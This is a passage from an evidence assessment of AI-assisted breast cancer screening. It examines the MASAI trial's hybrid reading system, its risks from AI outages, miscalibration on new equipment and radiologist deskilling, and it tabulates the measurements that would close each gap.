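- The CAD study compared the same people with and without the program. MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists who had none.

The two sets of results don't contradict each other either. MASAI reports average effects, broken down by women's age, breast density and type of cancer. An average gain could hide losses among the best radiologists, as an average effect of zero did in the CAD study. Only an analysis by reader and case difficulty could show whether the newer AI has avoided the problem. Experiments reviewed by Sánchez give some reason for concern, because readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong or it missed a cancer, though these experiments were small or simulated.

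### Outages, new equipment and lost practice

MASAI measured performance only while the AI was available. The reduction in workload means radiologists made about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2. If a programme kept only enough radiologists for that workload, they could read every mammogram once during an AI outage, but only about one in nine twice. In van Winkel's study, one radiologist alone found 46.9% of cancers, while one with AI found 60.2%.

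Screening has an advantage over the laboratory here, because mammograms don't have to be read immediately. In a trial deployment by Kelly and colleagues, a person typically first read a mammogram about two days after the examination, so an outage of a few hours would hardly matter. A longer outage would create a backlog that staff with no spare time could not clear after the AI returned. Spare time is scarce in Britain, which Warren and colleagues say has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that an AI screening trial will not solve the immediate shortage.

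Google's AI could not read 8.7% of the British cases, for reasons such as breast implants or too many images in the examination, so two people would still have to read cases like these every day. A programme that planned for this would keep some second readers in regular practice, which would also help during an outage.

The AI can also perform badly while online. When Kelly and colleagues ran it at two services without letting it affect patients, it flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using mammograms that were about eight years old, and the equipment and the readers' habits had since changed. After they raised the threshold, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10%. Ciurescu and colleagues found that the accuracy of AI alone varied so widely across 14 studies that a programme can't assume its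 AI will match the published average.

Long-term effects on skill are even less certain. MASAI enrolled women for less than 20 months, and its main results concern patients, not how well radiologists read without AI afterwards. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experienced doctors lose skill. The loss might be smaller in mammography, because radiologists read images after the exam without the time pressure of a patient on the table, or larger, because a 44% cut in readings means less practice.

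### The completed assessment

| Step | Evidence | Gap | Measurement that would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and baseline | MASAI's hybrid found 29% more cancers than two radiologists, with the same specificity | No comparison with the AI alone, and no data on deaths | Score the AI alone on the trial's mammograms at the hybrid's false-positive rate, and follow deaths |
| Arrangement | In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram | A low AI score removes the second reader | Count interval cancers separately for mammograms read once and twice |
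| Joint failure | One radiologist and the AI both missed about 40% of cancers in van Winkel's study, compared with 27% expected from independence | The count includes cancers that nobody could have seen | Have experts re-examine the earlier mammograms and count the visible cancers that both missed |
| Settling disagreements | British readers wrongly overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer and rightly on 2,307 without | The study used past cases, so no woman's care depended on the decisions | Record every reader's answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the outcome during live screening |
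| Influence on the reader | CAD helped weaker readers and hindered the best ones | MASAI's averages may hide similar differences | Show radiologists cancers that the AI missed, with and without its output, and compare their conditional miss rates |
| Outage and takeover | Google's AI could not read 8.7% of cases, and it flagged too many women when first deployed | Nobody knows how a programme with fewer readers would cope with a long outage | Switch the AI off for a planned period and record delays, detection and false positives |
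| Skill over time | Colonoscopy studies conflict | They may not apply to mammography | Test radiologists without AI before adoption and every year afterwards, alongside a group that never uses it |

A trial in England could provide some of these measurements. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial could record how readers settle disagreements, but its size alone would not show what happens during an outage or after years of reliance on the AI.

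The present evidence supports a claim about reliability in ordinary screening, with limited support for resilience. An assessor could word it like this:

In the hybrid system studied in MASAI, AI decides whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marks suspicious areas. In the Swedish screening population studied, this hybrid finds an estimated 29% more cancers at screening than two radiologists without AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with the same specificity and 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers are unlikely to be more than 18% higher. These findings apply while the AI is available and correctly adjusted to local equipment. The evidence does not establish that the hybrid outperforms the AI alone at the same false-positive rate, or that it keeps its advantage over two radiologists during a long outage, after a change of equipment or after years of use.
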